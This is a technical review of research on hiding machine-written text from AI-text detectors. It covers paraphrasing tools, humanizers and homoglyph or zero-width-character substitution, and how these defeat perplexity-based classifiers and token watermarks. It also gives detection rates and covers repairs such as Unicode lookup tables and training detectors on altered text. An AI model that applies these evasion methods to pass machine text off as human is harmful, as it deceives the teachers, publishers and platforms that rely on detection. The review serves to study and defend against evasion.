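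In the audit, the humanizers that fooled detectors more often tended to preserve fewer details, perhaps because they change the text more, but the evidence is weak. Across the 11 tools, the correlation between keeping details and passing as human was −0.46, with an uncertainty range of −0.65 to 0.08, which includes zero. Undetectable AI altered some detail in 11 of the 20 documents, even though detectors mostly recognised its output.

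Rewriting can preserve most facts. The open humanizer in the same audit kept nearly all the numbers and names in its federal agency texts, though these were a different kind of text from the leaderboard's essays and marketing copy, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In a trial run, however, one version of that humanizer misspelled the building name "Champlain Towers South" as "Champlian Towers South". The program would not have counted this error because it didn't check building names.

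### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually can't read thousands of rewritten texts, so they compute a similarity score between each original and its altered version. Macko and Kopal's study of Central European languages used several such scores, and the results differ sharply between paraphrases and homoglyphs. A short example makes the reasons easier to see. Take three versions of one sentence:

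- Original: The paper describes a new method
- Reworded: A new method appears in the paper
- With homoglyphs: the original, with one look-alike letter in each of "paper", "describes" and "new"

METEOR, a measure from machine translation research, matches single words. It combines P, the share of the new version's words that match, with R, the share of the original's words that match:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

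It then lowers F when the matching words are scattered, multiplying it by 1 − 0.5 × (runs/matches)³, where a run is an unbroken series of matching words. (The full measure can also match synonyms and words with the same stem.) The reworded sentence keeps five words in two runs, "a new method" and "the paper". P is 5/7 and R is 5/6, so F is 0.82 and the score is 0.79. In the homoglyph version, only "the", "a" and "method" match, each as a separate run, so F is 0.5 and the penalty halves it to 0.25.

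Word-frequency similarity compares how often each word occurs in two texts, ignoring word order. It is the cosine of the two sets of counts, which is 1 when the words occur in identical proportions and 0 when the texts share no words. The reworded sentence shares five words with the original, so their similarity is 5/√(6 × 7), or 0.77. The homoglyph version shares three of its six words with the original, so its similarity is 0.50.

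Character 3-gram overlap is the number of three-character sequences, counting spaces as characters, that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either text. The original sentence has 30 of these sequences. Each swapped letter changes only the three that contain it, so 21 remain and the overlap is 21/39, or 0.54. The reworded sentence shares 17 with the original, for an overlap of 17/44, or 0.39.

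BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, even when their words differ. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each token with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarity of the pairs. Computing it requires a model, so the table doesn't include a score for the example.

| Measure | Example: reworded | Example: homoglyphs | Macko and Kopal: paraphrased | Macko and Kopal: homoglyphs |
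|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.477 | 0.216 |
| Word-frequency similarity | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.684 | 0.311 |
| Character 3-gram overlap | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.429 | 0.619 |
| BERTScore | – | – | 0.824 | 0.872 |

The study's figures follow the same pattern as the example. On the two measures that match whole words, the homoglyph texts score less than half as high as the paraphrases, although they look the same as the original to a reader. These measures count each word as either a match or not, so one foreign letter in "paper" makes it count as a completely different word.

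The tool has about a 10% chance of replacing each letter, so the chance of staying unchanged is roughly 73% for a three-letter sequence (0.9³), 59% for a five-letter word and 35% for a ten-letter word. The 73% figure implies a 3-gram overlap of about 0.57, near the 0.619 that Macko and Kopal measured. Word-frequency similarity fell more than the share of unchanged words would suggest, perhaps because the word-splitting program cut words with mixed alphabets into fragments and counted those as new words.

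In Macko and colleagues' 2024 study, the letter-swapping tool's output had a word-frequency similarity of only 0.18 to the original articles. Articles by GPT-4 had a similarity of 0.67 to the human articles they were paired with. By this measure, an article with a tenth of its letters swapped is less similar to its original than a GPT-4 article is to a human article on the same subject.

BERTScore is harder to interpret. The difference between 0.824 and 0.872 is small compared with the variation between texts, and in the 2024 study the order was reversed, with ChatGPT's paraphrases scoring 0.867 and the letter-swapping tool 0.778. The paired human and machine articles in that study scored between 0.62 and 0.69 even though they were entirely different texts, so a BERTScore of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the meaning survived.

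METEOR scores also varied between the two studies. The same letter-swapping tool scored 0.568 on news articles in 2024, close to ChatGPT's 0.566, but 0.216 on Macko and Kopal's mixture of news and social media posts. The short posts can't explain the whole drop, because even if every post had scored zero, news at 0.568 would have kept the average above 0.28. The languages also differed, which may account for the rest. Scores like these are useful for comparing methods within a study but not for comparing studies.

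Whether a method preserves a text therefore depends on what has to stay the same. Homoglyphs leave the text unchanged for a sighted reader but disrupt software that searches it, counts it or reads it aloud. A paraphrase still works in that software, but it replaces the original wording and may get some facts wrong. None of the four measures would reliably catch these errors, because changing "30–40%" to "30–50%" alters one character in a document of several thousand. Macko and colleagues' definition of obfuscation requires only that the meaning stay the same. Homoglyphs meet that requirement for anyone reading the page by eye, but someone has to check a paraphrase's claims to know whether it does.

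### What can be undone

A program can reverse a homoglyph swap by looking up each foreign letter and putting back the Latin one. Shill and Nandi did this for English texts so heavily altered that their character 3-gram similarity to the originals was only 0.12, and the repair raised it to 0.99. Only 31% of the documents matched the originals byte for byte, because the swapping tool had replaced capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike and the lookup table listed only the Greek one. The other documents were readable but still contained a few Cyrillic letters. For zero-width characters, which a program only has to delete, 97% of documents were restored exactly.

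Mapping letters back can also damage genuine text in other alphabets. If an English essay quotes a Russian sentence, the same table will replace some of the Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. Repairing only words that mix alphabets avoids most of this damage but misses words made up entirely of look-alikes.

No lookup table can undo a paraphrase, because the new sentence doesn't show what the original wording was. "A new method appears in the paper" might have started as "The paper describes a new method", or the verb might have been "proposes", "tests" or "criticises". Shill and Nandi's clean-up restored none of the paraphrased documents, whose similarity to the originals stayed at 0.50. Researchers have trained models to guess the wording before a paraphrase, and a guess may be close, but nobody can confirm it without the original draft.

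## Whether paraphrasing makes a text longer

The effect of paraphrasing on length depends on the model, the instructions and the length of the original. When Macko and Kopal paraphrased texts in seven languages, the results were on average almost twice as long as the originals, though a few extreme outputs inflate that average. They remarked that the apparent increase in length might make the texts easier to detect. In an earlier study from 2024, however, Macko and colleagues tried three paraphrasers and two translation models, and all five shortened the text on average. Studies from 2026 mostly found growth, from about a quarter to about fourfold.

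### How the two studies measure length

The length ratio is the number of characters in the altered text divided by the number in the original, so a ratio above 1 means the text grew. Both studies first collapse repeated characters, so that "sssssss" counts as a single "s". They do this because language models sometimes get stuck repeating one character, and one such failure could dominate the average.

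Collapsing repeated characters also shortens ordinary words with doubled letters. "The paper describes a new method" has 32 characters and no doubled letters. "A new method appears in the paper" has 33, but the double p in "appears" counts once, so both sentences count as 32 characters and the ratio is exactly 1. Collapsing doesn't shorten a repeated phrase such as "no no no no", because no two identical characters are adjacent.

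Both studies also report edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the altered one, divided by the length of the original. Swapping three letters in the 32-character sentence gives 3/32, or 0.09. Each added character requires an insertion, so a text that becomes five times as long has an edit distance of at least 4.

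### A near-doubling in seven languages

Macko and Kopal took texts in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian from existing collections of news articles and social media posts. For each language, they drew 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts from each domain, or 1,400 of each kind in total. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini and Vicuna, had written the machine texts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B paraphrased the texts, and the letter-swapping tool from the 2024 study altered a separate copy.

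The paraphrases had an average length ratio of 1.988 (standard deviation 16.18) and an average edit distance of 1.489 (standard deviation 16.15). The homoglyph versions had an average length ratio of 1.061 (standard deviation 0.35) and an average edit distance of 0.099 (standard deviation 0.03). Macko and Kopal don't specify whether these figures cover all 2,800 texts or only the machine-written half, and they give no medians.

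The length ratio for paraphrases has a mean of 1.988 and a standard deviation of 16.18, about eight times the mean. A length ratio can't fall below zero, so a few texts must have grown enormously. At least one paraphrase was more than 130 times as long as its original. If a set of numbers runs from 0 to M and has mean m, its variance (the standard deviation squared) can't exceed m × (M − m), so M must be at least about 134 here.

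A single text can produce nearly the whole spread. If 1,399 texts have the same ratio and one text's ratio is higher by d, the standard deviation is about d/√1,400, so d must be about 605 to give the published 16.18. That one text raises the mean by 605/1,400, or 0.43, so each of the others has a ratio of 1.56. The table shows the same calculation for three and five extreme texts. These rows are hypothetical, and each reproduces the published mean and standard deviation.

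| Texts that grew enormously | Growth of each | Length ratio of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 600-fold | 1.56 |
| 3 | about 350-fold | 1.24 |
| 5 | about 270-fold | 1.02 |

The typical paraphrase may therefore have grown by half or hardly at all, and a median would show which. If the averages cover all 2,800 texts and only one text is extreme, the rest average about 1.68.

The extreme cases were probably very short posts. Human posts in the collection averaged 67 characters, or nine words, and posts from most of the models averaged 7 to 17 words. A 20-character post that becomes 12,000 characters has grown 600-fold, whereas an 800-character news article would have to reach 480,000 characters to grow as much.

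The extra text was probably not one character repeated thousands of times, because the length ratio would collapse such a run while the edit distance presumably would not. The two standard deviations, 16.18 and 16.15, are almost identical, so the same varied text probably accounts for both. DeepSeek-R1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and either leftover reasoning or a phrase repeated in a loop would fit this pattern. The paper shows no examples that would confirm either explanation.

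Averaging ratios also gives growth more weight than shrinkage. If a 100-word text grows to 200 words and a 200-word text shrinks to 100, the average ratio is 1.25, although the total length hasn't changed. The effect is largest when lengths change drastically. One paraphrase in the data that Shill and Nandi used contained only an ellipsis. In a sample of 1,400, a text cut to nothing lowers the average ratio by less than 0.001, while one that grows 600-fold raises it by 0.43.

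### Shorter paraphrases in 2024

Macko and colleagues ran ten obfuscation methods on about 8,000 human news articles and 66,000 articles by eight language models. The articles were in Arabic, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, German, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The team made up to ten attempts whenever a method returned a text unchanged, and produced about 740,000 altered texts. The table gives the average for each method, with the standard deviation of the length ratio in brackets. The last two rows are from Macko and Kopal's study.

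| Method | Length ratio | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT paraphrase | 0.920 (0.24) | 0.418 |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 0.756 (0.32) | 0.704 |
| Pegasus paraphrase | 0.556 (0.49) | 0.698 |
| Round-trip translation, M2M100 | 0.678 (0.24) | 0.467 |
| Round-trip translation, NLLB-200 | 0.638 (0.39) | 0.542 |
| Synonym replacement | 1.017 (0.02) | 0.046 |
| ALISON, edits to mislead a classifier | 1.005 (0.01) | 0.009 |
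| DFTFooler, edits to mislead a classifier | 1.004 (0.01) | 0.033 |
| Homoglyphs | 1.003 (0.00) | 0.094 |
| Homoglyphs with zero-width characters | 1.238 (0.03) | 0.495 |
| DeepSeek paraphrase (2025) | 1.988 (16.18) | 1.489 |
| Homoglyphs (2025) | 1.061 (0.35) | 0.099 |

In 2024, every method that rewrites whole sentences shortened the text on average. Averaging the ratios of new length to original length favours growth, so an average below 1 is good evidence that texts generally got shorter, though not that every text did. ChatGPT's average was only a third of a standard deviation below 1, so if its ratios followed a bell curve, more than a third of its paraphrases were longer than the originals.

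### Possible causes of the shortening

Macko and colleagues capped the output of ChatGPT, DIPPER and NLLB-200 at 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. The cap probably cut off few English texts, since the news articles in Macko and Kopal's study, which came from a later version of the same collection, mostly averaged between 105 and 165 words. It may have cut off more texts in Arabic or Ukrainian, because tokenizers trained mainly on English split those languages into many more tokens per word. Pegasus had a tighter limit of 60 tokens per sentence, which a long sentence in Czech or Russian could easily exceed.

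Caps don't explain all of the shortening, since M2M100 had no reported cap and still cut texts by about a third. M2M100 and NLLB-200 were both trained to translate mainly on single sentences, and such models may drop sentences when given a whole article. A round trip involves two translations, and either one can drop sentences. If both lose the same share of the text, each has to lose only about 18% to produce M2M100's ratio of 0.678.

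Because Pegasus and DIPPER are English models, a language identification program assigned 28% of Pegasus's output and 52% of DIPPER's to a different language from the original. Macko and colleagues think that Pegasus often failed to produce meaningful text and returned short strings of repeated characters, which lower the length ratio further. A switch of language can also raise the ratio. A Chinese article paraphrased into English has more characters even if nothing is added, because it takes several Latin letters to express what one Chinese character does. The averages for these two paraphrasers therefore mix failed outputs with real paraphrases and are a poor guide to how they change the length of English text.

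ChatGPT had none of these language problems, and the one-line instruction didn't mention length, so its 0.920 is that study's best estimate of how a plain request to paraphrase affects length. The contrast with DeepSeek's 1.988 may be due to the model, the runaway outputs or the short posts, none of which were part of the 2024 collection. An extra nine-word sentence doubles the length of a nine-word post but adds only about 8% to a 115-word article.

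### Longer rewrites in 2026

Karr and colleagues ran Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer, on 2,568 abstracts. A quarter were published originals and the rest were versions by Gemini 3 Flash. The average length rose 27%, from 180 words to 229. Only 10.2% of the abstracts got shorter, so a few very long outputs can't explain the increase.

Most of the extra length came from longer sentences. The average sentence grew from 23.6 words to 28.4, which implies that the number of sentences per abstract rose only from about 7.6 to 8.1. In one example, a 129-word abstract grew to 311 words but still had five sentences, averaging 62 words each. This example isn't typical, because Karr and colleagues selected the text whose detector scores had fallen most.

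The largest increase is reported in *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026), where Gemini rewrote 991 AI-generated answers to everyday questions on subjects such as wine pairing and budgeting. Each prompt named one of 55 authors, included an excerpt from that author's work and asked for a rewrite in the same style. The median length rose from 92 words to 428. Half of the rewrites were more than 4.1 times as long as the original, and the middle half were between 2.9 and 5.8 times as long.

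The increase varied widely with the author being imitated. Rewrites in the style of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a median ratio of 2.3, while those in the style of the columnist Heather Havrilesky had a median of 7.8. The lowest median for any author was 1.8.

These rewrites went well beyond ordinary paraphrasing. They usually turned a short answer into an essay, and Ameen and colleagues did not check whether they kept the original meaning. The model may also have copied the excerpt's length along with its style. The median prompt was 436 words long, presumably most of it the excerpt, and the median rewrite was 428, though this match could be a coincidence.

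Round-trip translation now seems to lengthen text too. *HOMURA* (2026), a paper on fitting machine translations into a time limit, measured round trips through several leading language models. Text grew with every model and in every language tested, and more than 60% of segments became longer. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from the 2024 study, which measured whole articles rather than segments. Still, the reversal suggests that the older translation models caused the shrinkage in 2024, rather than the round trip itself.

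Some recent rewrites, however, are shorter than the originals. In Creanga and Dinu's experiment with Mistral-7B, for example, the drop in the number of verbs implies that the rewrites were much shorter. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with language models' rewrites and found that the more a model shortened a text, the longer the words in its rewrite tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.3 in magnitude.

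That correlation also affects comparisons between studies, because Macko and colleagues counted characters while Karr and colleagues and Ameen and colleagues counted words. If a rewrite has fewer but longer words, its character count falls by a smaller percentage than its word count. Undetectable AI's output had more words, but the share with at least ten letters fell from 18.4% to 13.8%, so the abstracts probably grew by somewhat less in characters than the 27% they grew in words.

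### Asking for a particular length

A prompt can ask for extra length. Wang and colleagues took 38 passages of 80 to 300 words from US federal agencies and had two 2026 models, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, rewrite them in a stereotypical AI style. The prompt, which came from an earlier project, asked for 20% to 40% more length through added framing and summarising clauses. The AI texts were 6% to 30% longer than the human originals, so they tended to fall short of the target.

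The same prompt asked for a closing summary sentence and for sentences of 22 to 30 words. A 25-word summary adds 31% to an 80-word passage but only 8% to a 300-word one. Adding the summary could produce much of the growth without any attempt to reach a percentage target.

There is less evidence on whether asking for the length to stay unchanged works. Ameen and colleagues added this instruction to 25 of their prompts, apparently because the rewrites were coming out too long, but they don't report results for those prompts separately. Every author's median ratio was at least 1.8, so there is no sign that the instruction worked well, though the combined figures can't show how much it helped. Neither study tested the instruction directly by running the same texts with and without it.

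### Why homoglyph ratios are not exactly 1

Macko and colleagues measured a length ratio of 1.003 for their letter-swapping tool, although swapping one character for another shouldn't change a text's length. They don't explain the difference, but a likely cause is that they count adjacent identical characters as one. "Letter" then counts as five characters, but if the tool replaces one t with a look-alike, the word counts as six.

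The measured increase of 0.3% is close to what broken pairs should produce. At the tool's replacement rate of 10%, the chance that exactly one letter of a doubled pair changes is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. English has roughly two doubled letters per 100 characters, so broken pairs should add about 0.4% to a text's counted length.

Some look-alikes also consist of more than one character. The tool draws on Unicode's full list, and in one of Macko and colleagues' examples it replaced the v in the Spanish word "Universitario" with a backslash and a forward slash (\/), which adds a character. A tool that makes only one-for-one swaps would leave the actual number of characters unchanged.

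The same tool had a higher ratio, 1.061, in Macko and Kopal's study. Social media posts are a plausible reason, because people stretch words for emphasis. Collapsing repeated letters shortens "Nooooooooo" to two characters, but to four if a look-alike replaces one o in the middle. The word's ratio is then 2, although both versions have ten characters before collapsing. In a nine-word post, one such word noticeably raises the post's ratio.

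The edit distances support this explanation. If the tool had added many more characters in 2025 than in 2024, the edit distance should have risen about as much as the length ratio, since each added character counts as an insertion. The length ratio rose by 0.058, but the edit distance rose by only 0.005, from 0.094 to 0.099. Most of the apparent growth is therefore probably a side effect of collapsing repeated characters.

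The length ratio of 1.238 for the tool that also inserts zero-width joiners comes mostly from added characters that a reader can't see. The tool had a 20% chance of inserting a joiner at each position, which accounts for a ratio of about 1.20. It also puts joiners between doubled letters, but with two pairs per 100 characters this adds only about 0.01, so part of the remaining increase has some other cause.

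## Whether detectors catch text with homoglyphs

Most detectors that researchers have tested miss machine-written text once it contains enough homoglyphs, though a few instead flag all text as machine-written. Replacing the homoglyphs with ordinary letters before scoring restores most of the lost accuracy, so a detector's performance against homoglyphs depends as much on how its operator prepares the text as on the detector itself.

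### How an invisible change moves the score

In the earlier example, the sentence "President Joe Biden said" had a perplexity of about 2.4. Replacing the a in "said" with a Cyrillic а makes the tokenizer split the word into pieces, perhaps "s", "а" and "id". With invented probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.002 for those pieces, the perplexity over the five scored tokens rises to about 78. Creo and Pudasaini attribute the failure of perplexity-based detectors to this rise, because these detectors treat unpredictable text as human.

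Homoglyphs can make machine text less predictable to a language model than human writing is. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) used the smallest GPT-2 model to rank each word in 50 texts of each kind by how likely it was to come next, with 1 as the most likely. The average rank was 14 for machine text and 128 for human text. Replacing every e and a in the machine texts with look-alikes raised their average to 371. By this measure the altered texts resembled neither class, but a detector that only checks whether a text is less predictable than machine prose will classify them as human.

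Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT correct for unusual subjects but not for unusual letters. Text about a capybara that studies astrophysics makes a model unsure what comes next, so expected surprise rises along with actual surprise. A word broken up by a homoglyph raises actual surprise much more than expected surprise. In the earlier Fast-DetectGPT example, "Joe" was 0.8 standard deviations above the average for the tokens a model might have produced. A fragment with a probability of 0.0001 would be 4.6 standard deviations below it. Machine text normally gets a positive total, but enough of these fragments make the total strongly negative.

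Trained detectors fail for a different reason. Creo and Pudasaini examined ArguGPT, a RoBERTa classifier trained on argumentative essays. Such a classifier condenses a text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and its last layer classifies the embedding as human or machine. They plotted the embeddings of scientific abstracts in two dimensions, before and after replacing 10% of the characters. The unaltered abstracts formed separate human and machine groups. The altered abstracts, both human and machine, fell together in a third region, which the classifier's training had not covered. The last layer still labels texts in that region, and ArguGPT labeled them human. It flagged practically none of the altered machine texts in any of four collections, even with only 5% of the characters replaced.

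Homoglyphs don't necessarily make a detector label text as human, but Wolff and Wolff suggest that a classifier learns the features of machine text and treats everything without them as human.

Researchers disagree about what the tokenizer does to an altered word. Creanga and Dinu suggest that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare ones or into a generic "unknown" marker. For *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady and colleagues checked the tokenizers of three widely used models and found that all three split altered words into pieces without producing unknown markers. This helps detection because a model can learn to recognize the pieces if its training includes enough of them, whereas an unknown marker would erase the word.

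### Results on English text

Wolff and Wolff tested OpenAI's RoBERTa detector on 5,000 texts generated by GPT-2. It caught 97.44% of the unaltered texts. Replacing 1.5% of the characters with homoglyphs reduced that to between 14% and 42%, depending on which letters were replaced. Replacing every e and a reduced it to 0.26%. Swapping e for é, which any reader can see, reduced detection to 18%, so the drop comes from the unfamiliar sequence of character codes and doesn't require letters from another alphabet. Both the generator and the detector date from 2019, so the figures are now of historical interest.

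In 2024, Creo and Pudasaini repeated the test with seven detectors and five collections of English text, each with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. They replaced a random 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters with look-alikes, or replaced every character that had one. They altered both the human and machine texts, and used the threshold each detector's developers had set.

Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares a detector's verdicts with the truth:

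MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of machine texts that the detector flags and misses, and FP and TN are the numbers of human texts that it flags and passes. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A detector that correctly classifies 970 of 1,000 machine texts and 970 of 1,000 human texts scores 0.94. One that flags every text scores 0 by convention, although its F1 score, a more common measure, would be 0.67 on the same texts.

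| Characters replaced | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 15% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.01 |
| All that have a look-alike | −0.01 |

The starting average of 0.64 is low because two of the detectors, DetectGPT and OpenAI's, performed poorly at their default thresholds even on unaltered text. The good detectors fell just as far. On scientific abstracts, Binoculars caught 94% of the unaltered machine texts, 24% with 5% of the characters replaced and 3% with 10% replaced. (The paper's appendix appears to have its precision and recall columns the wrong way round, and these figures allow for that.)

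As more characters were replaced with homoglyphs, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster came to label nearly all text machine-written. Ghostbuster uses a weighted sum of several token-probability measures from weaker language models. On student essays, it caught 95% of the machine-written texts with no characters replaced and 76% with 5% replaced. With 10% replaced, it caught 99% but also flagged more than half of the human essays, which contained homoglyphs too. With 20% replaced, it flagged every essay.

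A plausible reason is that the altered texts produced values far outside the range on which Ghostbuster's developers had fitted the weights. A weighted sum keeps rising or falling as its inputs grow, so the weights alone determine whether Ghostbuster classifies a text with extreme values as human or machine-written.

### What happens to a watermark

A watermark doesn't depend on whether a text seems natural, so one might expect it to survive a change that no reader notices. But the check for a watermark works on tokens. In the 2023 scheme that Creo and Pudasaini tested, where each token sets the "green" list for the next, the test counts the tokens that are on their list:

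z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. In a 200-token passage with γ at 0.5, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, so 150 green tokens give a z of 7.1, which is very strong evidence of a watermark.

A homoglyph disturbs this count in two places. It replaces the original token with others that the model didn't choose, which are green only by chance. It also changes the green list for the next token, even if that token is unaltered. A token therefore counts as evidence only if both it and the one before it are unchanged.

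Suppose that 30% of the 200 tokens survive, scattered at random. Then only about 9% of the original tokens, or 18, are intact and follow another intact token. If the broken words bring the total to 300 tokens, about 155 are green, compared with the 150 expected by chance, and z falls to about 0.5, which is too low to distinguish the text from unmarked text.

Creo and Pudasaini tested a watermark detector on 200-token passages by OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. The detector's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was high on unaltered text (at least 0.8, judging by the overall average). It fell to 0.18 with 5% of the characters replaced and −0.01 with 10% replaced. They didn't test whether putting the original letters back restores the watermark, but it should, because the detector uses only the tokens, and the original letters produce the original tokens.

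### When the ranking turns upside down

In the 2024 comparison by Macko and colleagues, homoglyphs evaded detectors far more often than a plain ChatGPT paraphrase did (56.6% against 9.6%). The success rate for homoglyphs was 77% in English, 54% in Russian and 11% in Chinese. The Chinese rate was probably low because the tool's list of look-alikes includes few Chinese characters.

A success rate counts the texts that crossed a detector's threshold but doesn't show their final scores. Macko and Kopal instead measured AUROC on their texts in seven Central European languages.

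| Detector | Type | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Trained on Central European text | 0.974 | 0.935 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Trained on Central European text | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | Trained on Central European text | 0.972 | 0.775 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | Trained on Central European text | 0.954 | 0.522 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 0.800 | 0.082 |
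| Binoculars | Statistical | 0.776 | 0.271 |
| LLM-Deviation | Statistical | 0.697 | 0.361 |

XLM-RoBERTa's AUROC of 0.522 is a worse result than Fast-DetectGPT's 0.082, the lowest in the table, because 0.522 is close to guessing. Fast-DetectGPT ranks human and AI-generated text in nearly the reverse order, so its scores still separate the two well. Reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.918, which is higher than Fast-DetectGPT's result on unaltered text.

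This fits the token-splitting explanation, in which the fragments push machine texts below the human range. It also suggests that the human texts in the comparison contained no homoglyphs, because two groups with the same alteration would be unlikely to separate so sharply.

The detector's operator could flag texts that score unusually low as well as those that score unusually high. A low score would only show that a text had been altered, however, not whether a person or a machine wrote it. Lighter alteration would also shift the scores less, leaving some machine texts in the human range, where neither threshold would catch them.

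The two largest trained models, with two and three billion parameters, lost much less performance than the smaller ones. Macko and Kopal conclude that bigger detectors are more robust, but the comparison covers only four models, and the larger two also have a different design from the smaller two. Llama-3.2-3B's score of 0.935 also doesn't show how many altered texts it would catch at a strict threshold.

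How homoglyphs affect a detector also depends on the language model that does the scoring. In October 2026, Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on English texts from RAID, including altered versions in which look-alikes replace most of the letters. When Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-Neo for scoring, its AUROC fell from 0.83 on the original texts to 0.52 on the altered ones, but with the smallest GPT-2 it rose from 0.72 to 0.96. Both models use the same tokenizer, so they received identical fragments and must have given them different probabilities.

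Shill and Nandi don't explain the difference. In a heavily altered text, the same fragments may recur so often that some models soon start to predict them, which would make the text look machine-made. The rise doesn't show that this version is better at detecting AI text, because at a fixed threshold it also flagged 70% of human texts with homoglyphs.

AUROC can also rise when a detector stops catching altered texts at a low false positive rate (FPR). For RADAR, a trained detector, AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the texts were altered, while the share it caught at 1% FPR fell from 24% to zero. The altered texts must have scored above most human texts but below the threshold, which only the top 1% of human texts exceeded.

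### Putting the letters back

NFKC, the standard Unicode clean-up, doesn't reverse Cyrillic homoglyph substitution because it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged. In October 2026, Creanga and Dinu tested this with a RoBERTa detector that caught every machine text in the sample before any change. The detector missed 13% of the texts when 5% of the characters were replaced and 41% when 20% were replaced. Replacing more made no difference. It still missed 41% after NFKC, but only 2% after a lookup table turned common look-alikes back into Latin letters.

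The repair restored the detector's original performance, which was poor. At its default threshold, the detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-generated. At a threshold strict enough to avoid all of these false positives, it caught only 1.2% of machine texts. The fall from 41% to 2% is therefore good evidence that the table reverses the substitution, but little evidence of how useful the detector is.

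Shill and Nandi ran a more demanding test, with thresholds that flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts. They deleted zero-width characters, then applied their table of 47 look-alikes, then NFKC. The last column below is calculated from the percentages they report.

| Detector | Caught, unaltered | Caught, homoglyphs | Caught after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 8% | 66% |
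| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 58% | 23% | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38% | 61% | 34% |
| Lastde | 41% | 69% | 36% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 11% | 20% |
| Log-rank | 23% | 10% | 20% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 25% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 0% | 22% |

After the repair, every detector recovered between 86% and 104% of its original detection rate. The repair lowered the detection rates of Lastde and the GPT-2 version of Fast-DetectGPT because it removed the spurious signal along with the homoglyphs. Shill and Nandi conclude that published figures on homoglyphs mostly measure whether anyone cleaned the text first, and their table supports that well.

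On RAID, Unicode's full list of 1,861 look-alikes reversed 99.9% of the substitutions, while the short table reversed 99.3%. But the full list also changed 15% of the documents that nobody had altered, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine detectors then flagged more unaltered human texts. The full list also turns a look-alike of capital I into a small l, so a repaired "It" comes back misspelled as "lt".

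The short table did so well partly because it covers the characters that RAID's own tool inserts. In DetectRL, a collection whose texts were altered with a different tool, the short table reversed only 62% of the substitutions, while the full list reversed 98%. A short table takes little effort but misses some substitutes, and someone has to keep adding to it as new ones turn up.

Homoglyphs are harder to clean up in languages other than English. The clean-up in *DeBERTa-ConPara* also strips accents, turning é into e. This does little harm in English but would damage Czech or Polish, where accents distinguish words. A table that maps Cyrillic to Latin would corrupt a Russian text. Repairing only the words that mix alphabets would be safer, but none of these studies tested it.

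A language model could also restore the letters from context, without a table of homoglyphs, but it might change other words and leave traces of its own style in the text. Shill and Nandi used a cruder method, paraphrasing each document before scoring it, which reduced Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unaltered texts from 0.95 to 0.81. Optical character recognition, which Creo and Pudasaini list as a possible defence, reads the shapes of letters from an image and so ignores their character codes, but it can misread words that were correct.

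The simplest option is to refuse unusual characters altogether. In 2020 the website of GLTR, a tool that helps people spot machine text, didn't accept Cyrillic letters. Wolff and Wolff used é instead, and the tool's display still shifted towards the pattern of human writing.

### Training on altered text

Developers can train a detector on altered examples instead of cleaning the text. Macko and colleagues did this in 2024 with multilingual detectors. After training on homoglyph texts, the detectors' average AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.990 on such texts and from 0.844 to 0.955 on texts from the second tool, which adds zero-width characters. It fell slightly on unaltered texts, from 0.937 to 0.927, and on ChatGPT paraphrases, from 0.925 to 0.913.

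The 0.990 is suspiciously high, because the same detectors scored only 0.927 on unaltered machine texts. Macko and colleagues added altered machine texts to the training data but no altered human texts. A detector can then learn that a Cyrillic letter in a Spanish word means a machine wrote it, which is true throughout the training data but not in general. Such a detector would probably flag a person's essay that contained homoglyphs.

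The detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* avoids this shortcut because its training texts, which come from RAID, include altered human articles as well as altered machine ones. Mady and colleagues trained one version on raw text and another on normalised text, then scored both on RAID's hidden test set of 672,000 texts at 1% FPR. On homoglyph texts that had not been normalised, the version trained on raw text caught 85.78%, while the version trained on normalised text caught 11.05%. Normalising each text before scoring raised the raw-trained version's rate to 96.98%, the same as its rate on unaltered text.

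Normalising the training data hurt detection because it turned every homoglyph text back into its original. The team's software then deleted the copies as duplicates, so the detector was never trained on the altered versions. The deletion removed about 35% of the RAID texts, including those with zero-width characters and extra spaces. Training on raw text and normalising only when scoring worked better.

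Results for this model vary a good deal between training runs, and three runs of one configuration differed by almost 11 points at 1% FPR. That variation can't explain the rise from 85.78% to 96.98%, which comes from testing the same trained model with and without the clean-up. On two collections without any odd characters, the clean-up left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places.

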